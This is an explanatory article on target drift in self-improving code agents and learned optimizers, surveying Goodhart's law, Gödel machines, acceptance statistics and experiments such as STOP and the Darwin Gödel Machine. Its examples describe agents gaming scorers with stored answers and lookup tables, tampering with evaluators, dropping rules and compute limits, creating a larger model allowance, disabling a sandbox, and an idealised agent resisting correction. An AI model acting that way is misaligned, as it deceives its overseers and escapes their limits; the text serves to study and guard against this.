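# What experiments on self-improving code and learned optimizers show about target drift

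## What target drift means in a system that rewrites itself

A self-improving AI system proposes changes to itself, tests them and keeps some of them. Most current examples are agents, programs in which a language model works through a task by writing code, running it and reading the result. Such an agent can rewrite its own scaffold (or harness), the ordinary program around the language model, including its prompts, tools, memory and search procedure. Other systems learn or search for the rules used to train neural networks. In both cases, the designers cannot fully specify what they want, so they give the system a score to raise instead. Target drift occurs when, over rounds of improvement, what the system in effect optimizes moves away from what the designers want.

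The idea of a self-improving machine predates any machine that could improve itself. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, traces it to I. J. Good's argument about an "intelligence explosion" and to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving the rewrite useful. Practical systems replace the proof with a test, and the survey finds that the bottleneck in every family of these systems is the reliability of whatever does the testing.

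### One loop, part by part

Suppose a company wants an agent that repairs bugs in its customers' programs. The editor is a language model that reads the logs of failed repairs and changes the agent's scaffold. Researchers call an agent in this role a meta agent. The evaluator is a script that runs the changed agent on 50 buggy programs and counts how many then produce the right output. Under the keep rule, a changed version replaces the current one, called the incumbent, if its count is higher. The edit boundary lets the editor write only to the scaffold files, so the model's weights, the 50 tests, the scoring script and the keep rule stay fixed. The company also has a held-out test of 50 other repair jobs that play no part in choosing changes.

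| Round | Change to the scaffold | Score on the 50 tests | Held-out jobs repaired, of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | Run each repaired program before submitting it | 26 | 26 |
| 2 | Add a memory file of "useful outputs" | 33 | 27 |
| 3 | Shorten the prompt to fit longer programs | 35 | 29 |

Round 1 was a real improvement. In round 2 the editor found the expected outputs of six test programs in old logs and copied them into the agent's memory, so that the agent could submit programs that merely printed them. The score rose by seven and the held-out result by one. In round 3 both rose by two, but the shorter prompt no longer contained the sentence that forbade the agent to touch files outside the customer's project, and none of the 100 programs tests whether it does.

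In practice, self-rewriting systems often keep earlier versions in an archive and create new ones from any of them. The version whose code is edited to make a new one is called the parent, and it may not be the version that runs for customers. An agent's lineage is the chain of versions that leads from the first agent to it.

In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a loop with the same parts for eight days. Their system, AIDE², rewrites an agent that does machine-learning research. The editable part includes how the agent picks the next candidate solution to work on, which solution it returns and how it organizes its memory. A fixed spending limit per task and the keep rule are outside the boundary. The keep rule always selects the agent with the highest grade, and the grades come from data that the edited agent never sees. The loop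 accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites.

Whether this counts as recursive self-improvement depends on how strictly one defines the term. Srikanth and colleagues use it because each accepted rewrite becomes the agent that the next round edits. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) defines it by whether a retained change alters how the next improvement comes about, and counts the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, as a step in that direction. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard, requiring the system to revise the mechanism that produces its revisions and then reuse the revised mechanism. Neither the bug-repair example nor the eight-day run meets this standard; in the eight-day run, one human-built agent did all the editing.

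To test the strict claim that each round makes the system better at improving itself, researchers have to give an earlier and a later editor the same starting agent and the same budget, then compare what they produce. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, found 26 studies that claim a better improvement procedure, four of which had made that comparison.

### Four things that go by the name of target

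The intended aim is for the bug-repair agent to get customers' programs working without damaging anything else. The proxy is a score out of 50. Selection favours whatever behaviour raised that score, which from round 2 onwards includes printing stored answers. The fourth possible target is a goal represented inside the language model itself, if it has one.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) makes similar distinctions for ordinary training. The base objective is the criterion that training uses to select a model. The behavioural objective is the one an observer would infer from the model's behaviour. The mesa-objective is one the model uses internally to search among possible outputs, and many models may not have one. The paper gives the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in reliably but does no searching,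 because its designer did the optimizing. Similarly, a scaffold that has survived a hundred rounds of selection may behave as if it were pursuing a high score without containing any representation of a score.

The literature defines drift loosely. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) uses "goal drift" for an agent's departure from its instructions during one long run, without any rewriting, and measures it through behaviour. *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "Goal Drift Index" for self-improving systems, a weighted sum of changes in the meaning, wording, structure and statistical distribution of outputs, with weights fitted to human labels. Replacing a wrong answer with a right one changes the output's meaning and wording, so the index can change while the goal stays the same.

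How many of the four experimenters can see depends on the kind of evidence. In a mathematical model they can see all four, because they wrote them down. In experiments on scaffolds they have the proxy score for every round and the text of every edit, so they can often tell what selection favoured. Work on learned training rules provides the score used in training and the performance on new problems. Controlled measurements add a second evaluator that the researchers trust more, and track the gap between the two. Case reports can use logs to establish that an agent gamed its scorer, but they seldom establish how many agents did not. Observations and forecasts from people in the field do address the aim, but as judgements. To find a goal inside a model, researchers would have to examine the network itself, because a score curve doesn't show it.

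Progress towards the intended aim can be measured only with a further test, and that test can also be flawed. In the audit by Chen and colleagues, 60 per cent of the 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement report results on tasks that were not used in selection. Even these results can mislead if the grader shares the faults of the judge that guided the search, such as a bias towards long answers. If *b* is that judge's bias and λ is the share of it that the held-out grader also has, the measured gain differs from the true gain by λ times the growth in *b* over the run. Using a different source of judgement may lower λ, but using new tasks does not.

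In *The Ineliminable Anchor*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) extend this point. If two runs leave identical internal records but only one has drifted from its goal, a monitor that reads only those records must return the same verdict on both, so it will be wrong about one. They compare this to a bibliography, since reading the citing paper cannot show whether a cited paper exists. The argument applies only where such pairs of runs can occur. In the bug-repair loop, however, round 2 leaves a trace in the memory file that anyone who reads the file can see.

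### Five forms of drift

The form of target drift that researchers measure most often is a widening gap between proxy and aim. The idea behind it is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who remarked in 1975 that a pattern found in past data tends to break down once someone uses it to control events. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the remark from monetary economics through Keith Hoskin's rewording to Marilyn Strathern, who popularized it as a saying about measures that become targets.

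*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that selecting for a measure can fail to achieve the goal behind it. The simplest, regressional, requires no misbehaviour by anyone. Suppose the measure *M* equals the goal *G* plus noise. Selecting for high *M* then selects for both high *G* and lucky noise. If *G* and the noise are independent and normally distributed with equal spread, half of any lead in *M* is, on average, noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. Extremal failures occur when selection pushes into a region where the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds. Causal failures occur when an intervention breaks the link between them, and adversarial failures come from another party with goals of its own.

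El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak law, under which optimizing a measure further does not help the goal it stands for, from a strong law, under which it harms the goal. They prove that which law applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal, and that a long tail favours the strong law. Long tails are easy to imagine in code, where an agent with all 50 answers to a test in memory scores 50 but may repair nothing.

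Reward hacking means raising the proxy without a matching gain in the aim. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures it as Δ = *s*_val − *s*_test, the pass rate on tests that a coding agent can see minus the pass rate on hidden tests that combine the same features. One agent, asked for a compiler, produced a 2,900-line lookup table of test inputs. The same subtraction for the bug-repair agent, across its two sets of jobs, gives 0 after round 1 and 0.12 after round 2. The formula cannot separate gaming from incompetence, because an agent that builds each feature honestly but fails to join them up also gets a positive Δ. The paper's finding that weaker models show larger gaps fits incompetence at least as well as gaming.

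Evaluator tampering is reward hacking by way of the evaluator. If the scoring script had been inside the edit boundary, an edit could have made it return "pass" every time. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a teacher who changes the grades. Tampering is harder to recognize than it sounds because a repair also changes how the scoring behaves and can also raise the score. The two can be told apart only by comparing the change with the aim. In the AIDE² run, one task's scoring script crashed on all its cases whenever a single case failed, and the final agent contained a patch that stopped this. Srikanth and colleagues reasonably count the patch as a repair.

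A constraint can also disappear during rewriting, as the rule about customers' files did in round 3. Δ stayed at 0.12 in that round, so a monitor that tracked only the gap would have missed the loss. Pu and colleagues describe a real case from Roesner and Kohno's experiment on Hyperagents, a system whose meta agent can rewrite itself. Some practice tasks used self-signed security certificates, and the meta agent added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on a clean set.

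Tests can become inadequate when conditions change, even if the tests stay the same. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that checks permission before every protected action. An edit makes the agent more efficient by storing the answer and refreshing it only when a local version number changes, and the edited agent passes every test. The service then introduces delegated permission, which someone upstream can revoke without changing that number, so the agent keeps acting after its permission has been revoked. The stored test scores were accurate when the tests ran, but they did not reflect this change. In 22 of 48 histories, selecting programs by those scores kept such an unsafe program in place, although every affected archive held a correct alternative.

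Last, properties that nobody measures can shift in either direction. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent distil strategies from its own past work into memory over three rounds, with the model's weights unchanged. Its refusal rate on harmful coding requests fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent. In the AIDE² lineage, reward hacking fell from 55 to 32 per cent on a separate set of 38 cases, though it had never counted towards any grade. That is a difference of about nine cases in a single lineage, so it shows that a benign shift can happen but gives little evidence of how often.

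### A fixed flaw and a changing goal

In round 2, the behaviour that selection favours changed, while the proxy and the keep rule stayed the same. That change is enough to count as target drift here, even though the agent's goal need not have changed from repairing programs to matching outputs. The scoring script has compared outputs from the start, so it would have rewarded a list of stored answers at any time, but the search didn't find one until round 2.

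Luck can also look like drift. Chen and colleagues work out what happens in a loop whose proposals are all useless, where each version's score is its true quality plus independent random error and the keep rule accepts any higher score. The expected number of accepted changes is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(*N*+1) for *N* proposals, which comes to 4.2 for 99. With normally distributed errors, the recorded score rises by an average of 2.51 standard deviations over the 99 proposals. For an agent that passes each of 50 tests with an even chance, one standard deviation is about 3.5 tests, so the company would see a gain of nearly nine tests even though the agent hadn't improved. Real errors are correlated across versions, which can shrink the effect. AIDE² accepted seven rewrites in its main run, and two and four in two repeats. Those counts alone would hardly distinguish it from a useless loop. The evidence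 for real improvement is that its agents also gained on four outside benchmarks.

The criterion can also change when the loop can revise its own evaluator, so that scores from different rounds no longer share a scale. Chen and colleagues call this criterion drift. Pu and colleagues cite a system that developed skills and evaluators together. After its designers removed the fixed reference points, almost everything passed a metric for written reports.

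These explanations call for different checks. A lucky score tends to fall when someone reruns the same version on fresh tests. A score that comes from a constant flaw in the evaluator holds up in reruns with that evaluator but falls once engineers repair it. A changed criterion shows up when the original evaluator scores the late versions. If a model had acquired a new goal of its own, repairing the evaluator would remove the reward for one behavior that serves the goal but leave the goal in place. Most experiments on self-improving code stop before testing whether a goal persists after such a repair, and a rising score with a flat held-out result is not enough by itself to show that goals have changed.

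### Two kinds of learned optimizer, and three places to make a change

The phrase "learned optimizer" has two meanings, and evidence about one does not apply to the other. In the first sense, it is a trained rule for updating a network's weights. Ordinary gradient descent changes the weights *w* by a fixed formula, *w* ← *w* − α∇*L*(*w*), where *L* is the error to reduce and α is a step size. A learned optimizer replaces this formula with *w* ← *w* + *f*(∇*L*(*w*)), where *f* is usually a small neural network. Its designers train *f* on a meta-objective, such as the error that remains after a stretch of training steps called an unroll. Drift in this sense occurs when, for example, the rule does well over the unroll but badly over the longer training it was meant for.

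In the second sense, a learned optimizer is a trained model that itself searches for ways to meet an objective. Hubinger and colleagues call this a mesa-optimizer and treat trained update rules as a separate subject. Their toy example is an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Because "reach the door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward throughout training, the agent could learn either objective. If it is then placed among blue doors and red objects, it may navigate skilfully to a red object instead of a door, even though no one tampered with a score and no test leaked. Designers assign an update rule the task of optimizing and choose its meta-objective, but nobody writes down a mesa-objective.

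Where a self-improving system makes its changes also affects how engineers can inspect and reverse them. An edit to a scaffold is text, so engineers can read it and restore a sentence that an earlier round deleted. They can also read a change to training code, but its effect appears only in the models that the code later trains. Pu and colleagues classify such edits by function. An instruction to run tests before submitting a repair changes how the agent works, while a rule for choosing which corrected repairs go into the training data changes how later agents learn. When the changes are in the weights, there is no deleted sentence to restore. Shao and colleagues tested models that had trained on self-generated tasks and found that safety scores had fallen in every one. To correct a change of that kind, engineers have to return to an earlier copy of the weights or train the model further.

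## What mathematical models of self-modification predict

### Proof as the condition for a rewrite

The Gödel machine has the strictest rule for keeping changes to its own code, because it must first prove that a change raises expected utility. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the machine as having two parts, a problem solver that deals with the outside world and a proof searcher. The proof searcher starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own code, whatever is known about the environment, and a utility function *u*, which the program should maximize. It searches through possible rewrites and proofs until it proves a target theorem, which states that making a particular rewrite now gives higher expected utility than leaving the code alone. The machine then makes the rewrite, which may replace any of its software, including the proof searcher.

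If the machine leaves its code alone, it keeps searching, so the theorem also compares the rewrite with any better one that the searcher might find later. Schmidhuber concludes that every accepted rewrite is globally optimal, given *u* and a consistent set of axioms. The machine can rewrite *u* itself, but only after proving that the new function is better according to the old one. This rules out drift away from *u*, but it doesn't correct any mismatch between *u* and what the designers wanted. If an environment rewards repeating one simple action forever, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, and repeat the action.

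Such proofs are out of reach for the systems that people now build. A proof that a shorter prompt helps the bug-repair agent would need axioms describing how a large language model responds to that prompt and what programs customers will send. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) identifies this as the practical obstacle, since the formalism itself can handle probabilities. The search is also very slow. Schmidhuber's initial searcher gives each proof-writing program a share of the running time that shrinks with the program's length. In a language of ten instructions, a program 30 instructions long gets a share of 10⁻³⁰, so finding it takes roughly 10³⁰ times as long as running it. Schmidhuber also acknowledges that some true improvements have no proof.

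Practical loops therefore rely on tests instead of proofs. Besides being less certain, a test on fifty repair jobs gives evidence only about similar jobs, and it compares the new version with the current one, not with what further search might find. A Gödel machine's proof covers all the later rewrites that the present one makes possible, but a test score doesn't measure this, so a high-scoring agent may be a poor starting point for the next edit.

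### Agents that can change their own goals

A Gödel machine protects its utility function because it judges every change by the function it has now. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines other ways of judging changes. It compares three agents in a model where each action affects the world and also selects the agent's next policy (its rule for choosing actions) or its next utility function.

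| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects future actions to come from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have then | Its present or its future policy | Gives itself a function that is always satisfied |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present policy | Is indifferent to self-modification and may damage itself |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | The policy it will have after the change | Keeps acting optimally by its original function |

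In one example, an agent plays chess through a text interface with a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. The hedonistic agent makes this change because its future self will then rate every position as perfect. The realistic agent foresees that its future self would stop trying to win, which is bad by its present utility function, so it leaves the function alone.

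*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already proved that an agent of the realistic kind will not modify itself if it makes only changes that bring a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues drop that condition and show that even when the agent breaks ties arbitrarily, every policy it adopts still acts optimally by the original utility function. They assume that the agent starts with an optimal policy, knows what each self-modification will do, and has beliefs and utilities that do not depend on the modifications themselves. Their theorem covers only the situations that the agent reaches. It also allows the agent to tamper with the chess program so that it reports wins, because that changes the utility function's input, not the function itself. If the designers got the original function wrong, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it.

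These theorems do not directly describe current coding agents, because those agents are not known to maximize an explicit value function. But the distinction between the agents in the theorems also applies to the rules a self-improving loop uses to decide whether to keep an edit. If the edited version supplies its own evaluator, the loop scores the change by the standard that the change introduces, as the hedonistic agent does. Scoring the new version with the old evaluator at least keeps the standard constant.

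### Drift with no change of goals

A self-improvement loop can make an agent worse even when its standard stays constant. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) model an agent as a program with a true score that may be impossible to compute. A gate, an automatic procedure that always reaches a decision, accepts or rejects each proposed replacement. They prove that no gate can both accept every true improvement and reject everything else.

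For any gate, the proof constructs a candidate that the gate judges wrongly. Suppose that the incumbent scores 0. The candidate's code runs the gate on the candidate itself, then gives the wrong answer if the gate accepts and the right answer if it rejects, so the gate either accepts a useless change or rejects a real improvement. Randomizing the gate's decisions does not help. If a gate flips coins and errs at most a third of the time, simulating every sequence of flips would yield a gate that never errs, which the theorem rules out. Hiding the gate's code may stop a proposer from constructing the candidate, but the candidate still exists. The problem is no easier if the gate only has to pick one improvement from a list that contains at least one.

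These are worst-case results. Moser and colleagues note that their result for a gate that judges single candidates is close to Rice's theorem, a classical result about what programs can decide about other programs. A time limit removes the paradox. If the score counts only answers given within *T* steps and the list of proposals is finite, the gate can run every proposal. The self-referring candidate then fails because it cannot finish running the gate within *T* steps.

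The drift result applies in this well-behaved setting. For example, a benchmark might have 50 tasks and count only answers given within the time limit. The starting agent solves all 50, but too slowly to score. Each update makes the agent fast on one task but causes it to stop attempting another.

| Accepted updates | Solved in time (benchmark score) | Solved too slowly | Failed | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
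| 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 1 | 1 | 48 | 1 | 49 |
| 10 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| 25 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 25 |

A gate that makes no errors as measured by the benchmark accepts all 25 updates, and every one of them lowers the true score. No part of the system acquires a new goal, tampers with the evaluator or refers to itself. The losses appear only after the time limit, so the gate cannot detect them. Moser and colleagues built this chain by hand, so it shows that such drift is possible but not how often real proposers produce it. They recommend re-running accepted versions from time to time with a larger time budget, which would expose the losses. It is not known how fast drift could grow if the proposer adapted to the schedule of these re-runs.

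### Picking the best of many noisy candidates

The gate in that example measures its proxy exactly, but most evaluators are also noisy, so the regressional form of Goodhart's law applies to them. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed with equal spread, on average half of the winner's lead over the mean score comes from error. That lead grows with the number of candidates the loop compares. If quality and error each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the score has a standard deviation of √2, and the best of *n* candidates scores, on average, √2 times the expected maximum of *n* standard normal draws.

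| Candidates | Expected score of the best | Its expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

A larger search still produces a better agent, even though the gap between score and quality widens from 1.09 to 2.29. The gain depends on how much the candidates differ in quality. If the spread of quality is a quarter of the spread of error, the highest-scoring of 100 candidates has a score of about 2.6 and a quality of about 0.15.

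Selection can make an agent worse when most proposals are harmful. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) analyses a loop in which every proposal does the same small amount of damage and each round uses fresh tests. Suppose each proposal makes the bug-repair agent fail two more tests out of 50, and the measured difference has a standard error of two tests. About 16 per cent of proposals will still look like improvements. Over 20 rounds, the loop accepts about three proposals and the agent ends up passing about six fewer tests, although the logged gains total about three.

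Hu and Tang then ran real loops, in which small language models rewrote their own instructions. After the first round, only 4 to 39 per cent of rewrites were improvements, depending on the setting. In a study whose design they had fixed in advance, the loop's final score exceeded its held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points when it selected rewrites on 16 tasks, and by 1 to 5 points when it selected them on 256. The decline in accuracy did not appear, even on the task where an exploratory run had suggested one. There, loops with 16 tasks ended 0.6 points below their starting accuracy (standard error 0.7), although their own scores had risen by 12.5 points. This is possibly because the loops reused the same tasks in every round. Instructions that score well by luck then keep their inflated score, and a new candidate has to beat that score to replace them.

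Quality stops rising when errors are heavy-tailed, which means roughly that huge errors are common enough that most very high scores come from one huge error. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider candidates whose scores exceed a threshold. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of these candidates falls back to that of candidates picked at random as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without bound. For example, suppose quality is standard normal, errors start at 1, and the chance of an error above *x* is 1/*x*³. Average quality is then about 1.3 for candidates that score above 3, 0.31 for those above 10, and 0.03 for those above 100.

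Developers often keep a language model close to its starting behaviour when they train it on a learned reward, but this does not remove the danger. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the reward's error is heavy-tailed, some models can earn arbitrarily high reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model and being no more useful than it. The rewards from two open reward models they examined mostly looked light-tailed, which suggests that the errors are too. Their results on average quality also assume that error is independent of quality, and they think real reward models violate this assumption.

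A test score with a maximum cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, but a rare exploit that earns full marks can have the same effect. If one candidate in 1,000 contains such an exploit and one in 100,000 earns full marks without one, about 99 per cent of perfect scores come from the exploit.

### Statistical acceptance rules and the reused benchmark

Engineers can require stronger evidence than a higher score before they keep a change. *PACE* (2026) compares the usual rule, which keeps any change that scores higher, to testing many hypotheses on one dataset and publishing whatever comes out significant. AIDE²'s keep rule is vulnerable to the same problem. Of the 90 studies that Chen and colleagues audited, 17 used a promotion rule that allows for noise.

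Wu and colleagues replace the Gödel machine's proof with a statistical certificate. The system may choose a candidate by any means, but it must then freeze the candidate and test it against the current version on fresh evidence. The designers set a total risk δ for the whole run and allow the *k*-th test an error rate of δ/[*k*(*k*+1)]. These rates add up to no more than δ, so the probability of ever accepting a change that fails to improve the measured objective is at most δ. With δ at 5 per cent, the first test may err 2.5 per cent of the time and the tenth 0.045 per cent. The candidate must be unable to alter the evaluator or the record of how much of δ has been used. The certificate covers only the objective the designers declared, so it does not correct for a badly chosen objective.

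The guarantee requires many evaluations. In one experiment, the system tuned a program for numerical integration, and a quick screen on eight tasks accepted at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5 per cent of 2,000 runs. The certificate accepted none but needed about nine times as many evaluations. An ordinary 5 per cent test on fresh evidence also accepted none, with fewer evaluations than the certificate. In simulations with weaker effects, the certificate made fewer errors than the ordinary test, but almost all the errors it prevented involved changes with no effect. It also missed enough real improvements that the final system was worse than with the ordinary test.

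Most loops don't have fresh evidence for every test. When a loop reuses one benchmark, later candidates depend on earlier results from the same tasks, which breaks the assumption behind standard tests. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, handle this by restricting feedback. Under their rule, REUSE, the proposer learns which candidate was promoted, if any, but sees no scores. The benchmark can then influence the search only through the sequence of promotions. With *K* candidates per round and *p* promotions before round *t*, there are C(*t*−1, *p*)·*K*^*p* possible sequences, where C(*t*−1, *p*) is the number of ways to choose the *p* promotion rounds. REUSE divides its error budget among all the comparisons that could arise under any of these sequences.

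With eight candidates per round, three earlier promotions and a total risk of 5 per cent, each comparison's share in round 100 is an error rate of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶. A benchmark of 50 pass-or-fail tests could never meet that standard, even if the candidate passed all 50 and the incumbent failed all 50, because a fair coin would land heads 50 times in a row with a higher probability, 9 × 10⁻¹⁶. With 10,000 tasks, and versions that disagree on a tenth of them, the rule in round 100 reliably detects only gains of about 2.7 percentage points or more.

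Sun and colleagues tested the rule on loops in which a language model improved a classifier of forest types over 200 rounds. Across 30 runs with 2,000 evaluation tasks, a loop that always promoted the best-scoring candidate made about 390 promotions, 75 of them false, with no gain on held-out data. REUSE made about 96 promotions, none of them false. The final classifiers still improved by almost the same amount, 7.04 points in the first loop and 7.02 with REUSE, so the false promotions did no lasting harm. None of the stricter rules that Hu and Tang tested beat simple acceptance over whole runs, and using one conventional significance test reduced the gain on one task by 7 to 12 points. In these small settings, noise distorted the record of progress much more than it reduced the progress. Sun and colleagues also cite earlier work in which reusing benchmarks caused less overfitting than worst-case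 theory allows.

### What the models assume and what experiments can test

All these models assume that every version has a definite true score, which experimenters can only estimate.

The selection model predicts that an exaggerated gain shrinks as the loop selects on more tasks, as it did for Hu and Tang. If a gap persists when the benchmark grows from 50 tasks to 5,000 of the same kind, noise is not the cause, and a flaw in the evaluator becomes the likelier explanation. The results on tails predict that, as the search considers more candidates, held-out quality will keep rising if errors are light-tailed, but will rise and then fall if they are heavy-tailed or if rare exploits exist. Researchers can look for that fall when they measure how the gap grows under continued optimization. Moser and colleagues' construction suggests a check that needs less compute, which is to rerun every accepted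 version with ten times the time limit and count the tasks that earlier versions solved and later ones do not.

Everitt and colleagues' theorems are harder to test because they concern ideal planners. An experiment could compare loops that judge each new version with the old evaluator against loops that use the new version's own evaluator. But the result would be evidence about the rules for deciding which versions to keep, not about an agent's goals.

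The statistical models also leave out how the proposer changes. The calculations above draw candidates from a fixed distribution, and the acceptance rules apply to whatever proposals arrive. In Hu and Tang's loops, the quality of proposals changed quickly. On one task, 75 to 100 per cent of first-round rewrites were improvements, but most later ones did harm. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether a system that rewrites its own method of improvement can keep producing good proposals.

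## Experiments on coding agents that rewrite their own scaffolding

### Improving the improver

A program that improves other programs can also take its own code as input. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system of this kind built around a language model. The system starts with a short program, the seed improver, which receives a piece of code and a utility function that scores it. The seed improver prompts GPT-4 for several better versions, scores them and returns the best.

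To apply this program to itself, they needed a score for improvers. Let *D* be a set of practice tasks, each with a utility function *u* and a starting solution *s*, and let *I*(*u*, *s*, *L*) be the solution that improver *I* produces with language model *L*. The meta-utility of *I* is the average score of its solutions, where the sum runs over the tasks in *D*:

*û*(*I*) = (1/|*D*|) Σ *u*(*I*(*u*, *s*, *L*))

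Each round then computes *I*ₜ = *I*ₜ₋₁(*û*, *I*ₜ₋₁, *L*). In the first round, the seed improver prompts GPT-4 for better improvers, runs each candidate on the practice tasks and keeps the one whose solutions score highest. That candidate is the improver for the second round. GPT-4's weights never change, so Zelikman and colleagues do not count STOP as full recursive self-improvement.

The practice task was learning parity with noise. A program receives strings of ten bits, each with a label that depends on whether a hidden subset of the bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Some labels are wrong, and the program has to predict the labels of new strings. Averaged over five runs, accuracy on fresh instances started at about 61 per cent and rose over the first three rounds.

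GPT-4 proposed several search methods for the improver. The most common was beam search, which keeps the best few solutions and works on each of them. Another was simulated annealing, which accepts worse solutions less often as the search goes on. GPT-4 also wrote improvers that worked on one function at a time, and genetic algorithms that combined and mutated solutions. Many of the genetic algorithms mutated random characters, which almost always breaks a program. The general methods were standard, but GPT-4's training data ended in 2021, before researchers published most work on using them to organize calls to a language model.

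To test whether the gains were specific to parity, Zelikman and colleagues took one improver that had done well after four rounds and ran it on five other tasks.

| Task | Starting solution | With the seed improver | With the improved improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| String grid distance | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Modified quadratic assignment | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| 3-SAT | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
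| Maxcut | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| Parity without noise | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

The selected improver beat the seed improver on all five held-out tests, by 1.5 to 54 points. The largest gain was on 3-SAT, where a program looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. The tests covered only this one improver, which the researchers had picked for its good results.

With weaker models, average performance fell over the rounds of the same loop. Only three of 25 runs with GPT-3.5 gained as much as 3 per cent. Some of GPT-3.5's proposals were nearly harmless on the practice task but damaged the improver itself. One strategy replaced random strings in each line with a small probability. If each line has a 2 per cent chance of breaking, a ten-line solution survives intact 82 per cent of the time, but a 60-line improver only 30 per cent. Scores on short practice solutions don't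 reflect this greater damage to the improver. In other runs, the improver began returning its input unchanged, which ended all further change. Performance fell more slowly with Mixtral, an open model, because most of its edits were trivial.

In STOP, a fixed outer loop still calls the improver a set number of times. *Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) removed that loop. Its agent reads and replaces its own code in memory while it runs, including the function that decides what to replace next. With GPT-3.5 as its model, the agent scored 64.2 per cent on a set of mathematics problems in several languages, against 53.4 for a system whose meta agent stayed fixed. On hard science questions the two scored about the same, 34.9 and 34.6, with a margin of error of about three points. A version without restrictions scored far higher on everything, but it wasn't limited to GPT-3.5 and closed-book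 answers, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from better design and how much from better resources.

### Limits that disappeared in rewriting

Zelikman and colleagues limited how often an improver could call the language model and the utility function. They first wrote these limits into the seed improver's prompt, inside the edit boundary, and GPT-4 often left them out of its rewrites for "simplification". Where nothing enforced the limits, programs that ignored them scored higher, so the improver selected those programs. Selection therefore favoured losing the limits, whereas the rule about customers' files in the bug-repair example vanished because no test covered it. In at least one proposal, GPT-4 wrote code that created a second language-model object with a larger allowance than the one it had received. Zelikman and colleagues then moved the limits into the description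 of the utility function.

The utility function also had a flaw. It divided the number of predictions that matched the true labels by the number of labels, which gives the accuracy only if a program returns its predictions in the expected arrangement. Some rewritten programs did not, and the function reported an "accuracy" of over 1000 per cent. For example, if a program returns 50 predictions as a column instead of a row, the numerical library compares every prediction with every label. About half of the 2,500 comparisons match by chance, and dividing by 50 gives a score of 25, or 2500 per cent. A program can produce the wrong arrangement by accident, and the keep rule then retains it because of its high score.

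Zelikman and colleagues measured how often GPT-4 removes a safeguard. They added a flag to the seed improver that made new code run in a sandbox, an environment that limits what the code can do. They collected 10,000 independent rewrites and searched the text of each for a disabled flag or a direct command to execute code.

| Model | Unsandboxed rewrites | With a warning in the code |
|---|---|---|
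| GPT-4 | 0.42% | 0.46% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.12% | 0.17% |

The warning was a comment, "DO NOT CHANGE", next to the flag. It did not reduce the rate for either model, and the small increases could be due to chance. GPT-4's comments beside such changes gave reasons like efficiency, and Zelikman and colleagues found no mention of anything malicious.

Even a rate of 0.42 per cent matters because a loop draws many proposals. If they are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 disables the sandbox is 34 per cent. Whether that rewrite survives depends on its score, which disabling the sandbox can raise if the sandbox slows programs down or blocks a useful operation. The experiment did not test this, because it counted proposals without running the loop on them.

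### Branching from an archive

STOP keeps one improver at a time, so a bad rewrite also spoils the rounds that follow. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) keeps an archive of agents instead. The first agent runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and has two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. In each iteration, the system picks a parent from the archive. OpenAI's o1 reads the log of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement, which the parent makes to its own code. The child enters the archive if it can still edit code, whatever its score.

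Parent selection weighs performance against neglect. If an agent solves a share α of its tasks and has *n* working children, its weight is

*w* = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*)

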